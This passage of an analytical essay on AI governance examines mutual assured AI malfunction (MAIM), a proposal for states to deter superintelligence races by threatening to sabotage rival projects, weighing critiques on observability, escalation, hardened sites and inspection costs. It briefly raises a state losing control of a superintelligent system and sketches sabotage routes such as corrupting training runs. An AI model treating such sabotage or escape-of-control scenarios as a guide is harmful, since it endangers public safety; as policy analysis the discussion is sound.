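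But some harms may be too large to absorb. International health organisations aim to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new disease. If cases of an engineered virus doubled every week, they would increase about 20,000-fold in those 100 days, before mass vaccination had even started. Better ventilation, stocks of masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could slow the virus down, but few people would accept this as a reason to let everyone have a model that could help design it.

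The objection is strong for biological weapons but much weaker for most cyberattacks, where victims can restore systems and fix the flaw. Resilience can also complement restrictions. Even a few months of secrecy are more valuable if power companies use them to test their manual controls. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most persuasive as a warning against neglecting that work just because the restrictions seem to be working.

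### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, depends on attackers succeeding, while the other safeguards work despite it. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

The argument starts from the possibility that one state will be the first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. That state could develop weapons its rivals couldn't resist, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore watch for such a project and sabotage it before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying, and they may prefer to negotiate limits.

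Sabotage could start small. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it escalating from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The paper gives earlier examples of sabotage, such as the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research. For the arrangement to be stable, each side must be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing.

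Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, relies on prevention instead of retaliation. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They think current projects are vulnerable because the data centres are huge, security is lax and a state could block the supply of chips for months or years.

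#### Whether rivals could see enough

A state has to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor indicators, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. American officials said the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them in January 2025. Several companies may work on different parts of the problem, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it. Spying could also provoke a crisis, because the target can't easily tell whether an intruder is checking on its progress or stealing its methods.

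Missing a real attempt and acting on a false alarm would both be dangerous. Suppose a rival makes a real attempt in 2% of years, and an intelligence service raises an alarm in 90% of those years and in 5% of the others. Only about 27% of the alarms would be genuine (0.018 out of 0.067), so a government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They suggest watching specifically for large numbers of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave time to act. They also want states to agree on inspections and to tell each other what would provoke them.

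The reply is right that the danger exists anyway, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage reduce it. The proposed activity is also hard to recognise from outside, since a data centre running AI researchers may look much like one that answers customers. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, adds that progress may come in small steps, none of which seems worth a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. However, a power grid failure is easier to notice than AI systems doing research in a data centre.

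#### Escalation

The target of sabotage may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might ignore China's threat of sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers facing such a threat to their position have sometimes started preventive wars.

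A second problem is that sabotage may do too little damage to deter anyone. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival wreck it. So it may as well try. If success is worth 100 to the state and it has a 20% chance of succeeding, trying is worth 20 before subtracting the expected loss from sabotage. The threat deters the state only if it would lose over 25 more from sabotage than from stopping, because 0.8 × 25 = 20. Destroying a training run might not cause that large a loss. Destroying data centres and power plants might, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

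Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps going, because the state would have to spend money on defence that it could otherwise spend on research, and small acts of sabotage would warn it before anyone used missiles. This is a reasonable case for having smaller steps available, but it assumes that the target will read them as warnings. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed how easily someone could mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

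#### Hardened and dispersed sites

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state, which could rebuild, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting everything would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind. That is probably true of a commercial company in a close race, but it is less convincing for a government that has already decided the project is vital.

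*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals will be able to threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

MAIM therefore conflicts with much of the work on protecting model weights. An isolated network that keeps thieves out also keeps out a saboteur who wants to corrupt a training run. It is partly possible to prevent theft while leaving room for sabotage, because theft compromises confidentiality, while sabotage compromises integrity or availability. A data center could protect the weights by strictly limiting outgoing data and still depend on power lines and cooling equipment that a rival could damage. But damaging them is more visible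 and serious than quietly corrupting some calculations, so strong protection for the weights would still rule out the mildest forms of sabotage.

MAIM also offers no protection against a criminal who has stolen a model small enough to run in an ordinary office. It applies to a few enormous projects, and the argument for it is strongest while those projects are easy to see and easy to break into. They would no longer be easy to break into if defenders could keep attackers out, or easy to see if training spread to many small sites.

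### What these methods cost

Physical and human checks mostly miss software. Satellite images can show a 10 MW building but not whether someone has copied a terabyte of weights onto a drive, and counting chips doesn't reveal a better training method. These checks can therefore be much better at limiting the largest new training runs than at limiting the use of a stolen model, which may need only a few servers.

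They are also slow, since inspections may be weeks apart and a lawsuit can take years. The delay matters less for a training run that takes ten months than for a stolen model that someone could use the same day. A government could respond to the training run by switching off a data centre, but it would have to rely on resilience to deal with the stolen model.

Covering smaller data centres would require many more inspectors. Suppose four inspectors spend three days at each site every month. Visiting 1,325 sites, the upper estimate for data centres above 10 MW, would take about 870 inspectors working 220 days a year. Including sites down to 0.1 MW could raise the total to 30,000 sites and require nearly 20,000 inspectors, most of whom would be visiting data centres with no AI chips.

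The methods are intrusive. Inspectors need access to places that companies and armed forces normally keep closed, and some of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would monitor where AI researchers work. Questioning staff and tracking their jobs would be easiest in countries that already watch their citizens closely, but employees there would also have the most to fear from telling an inspector the truth.
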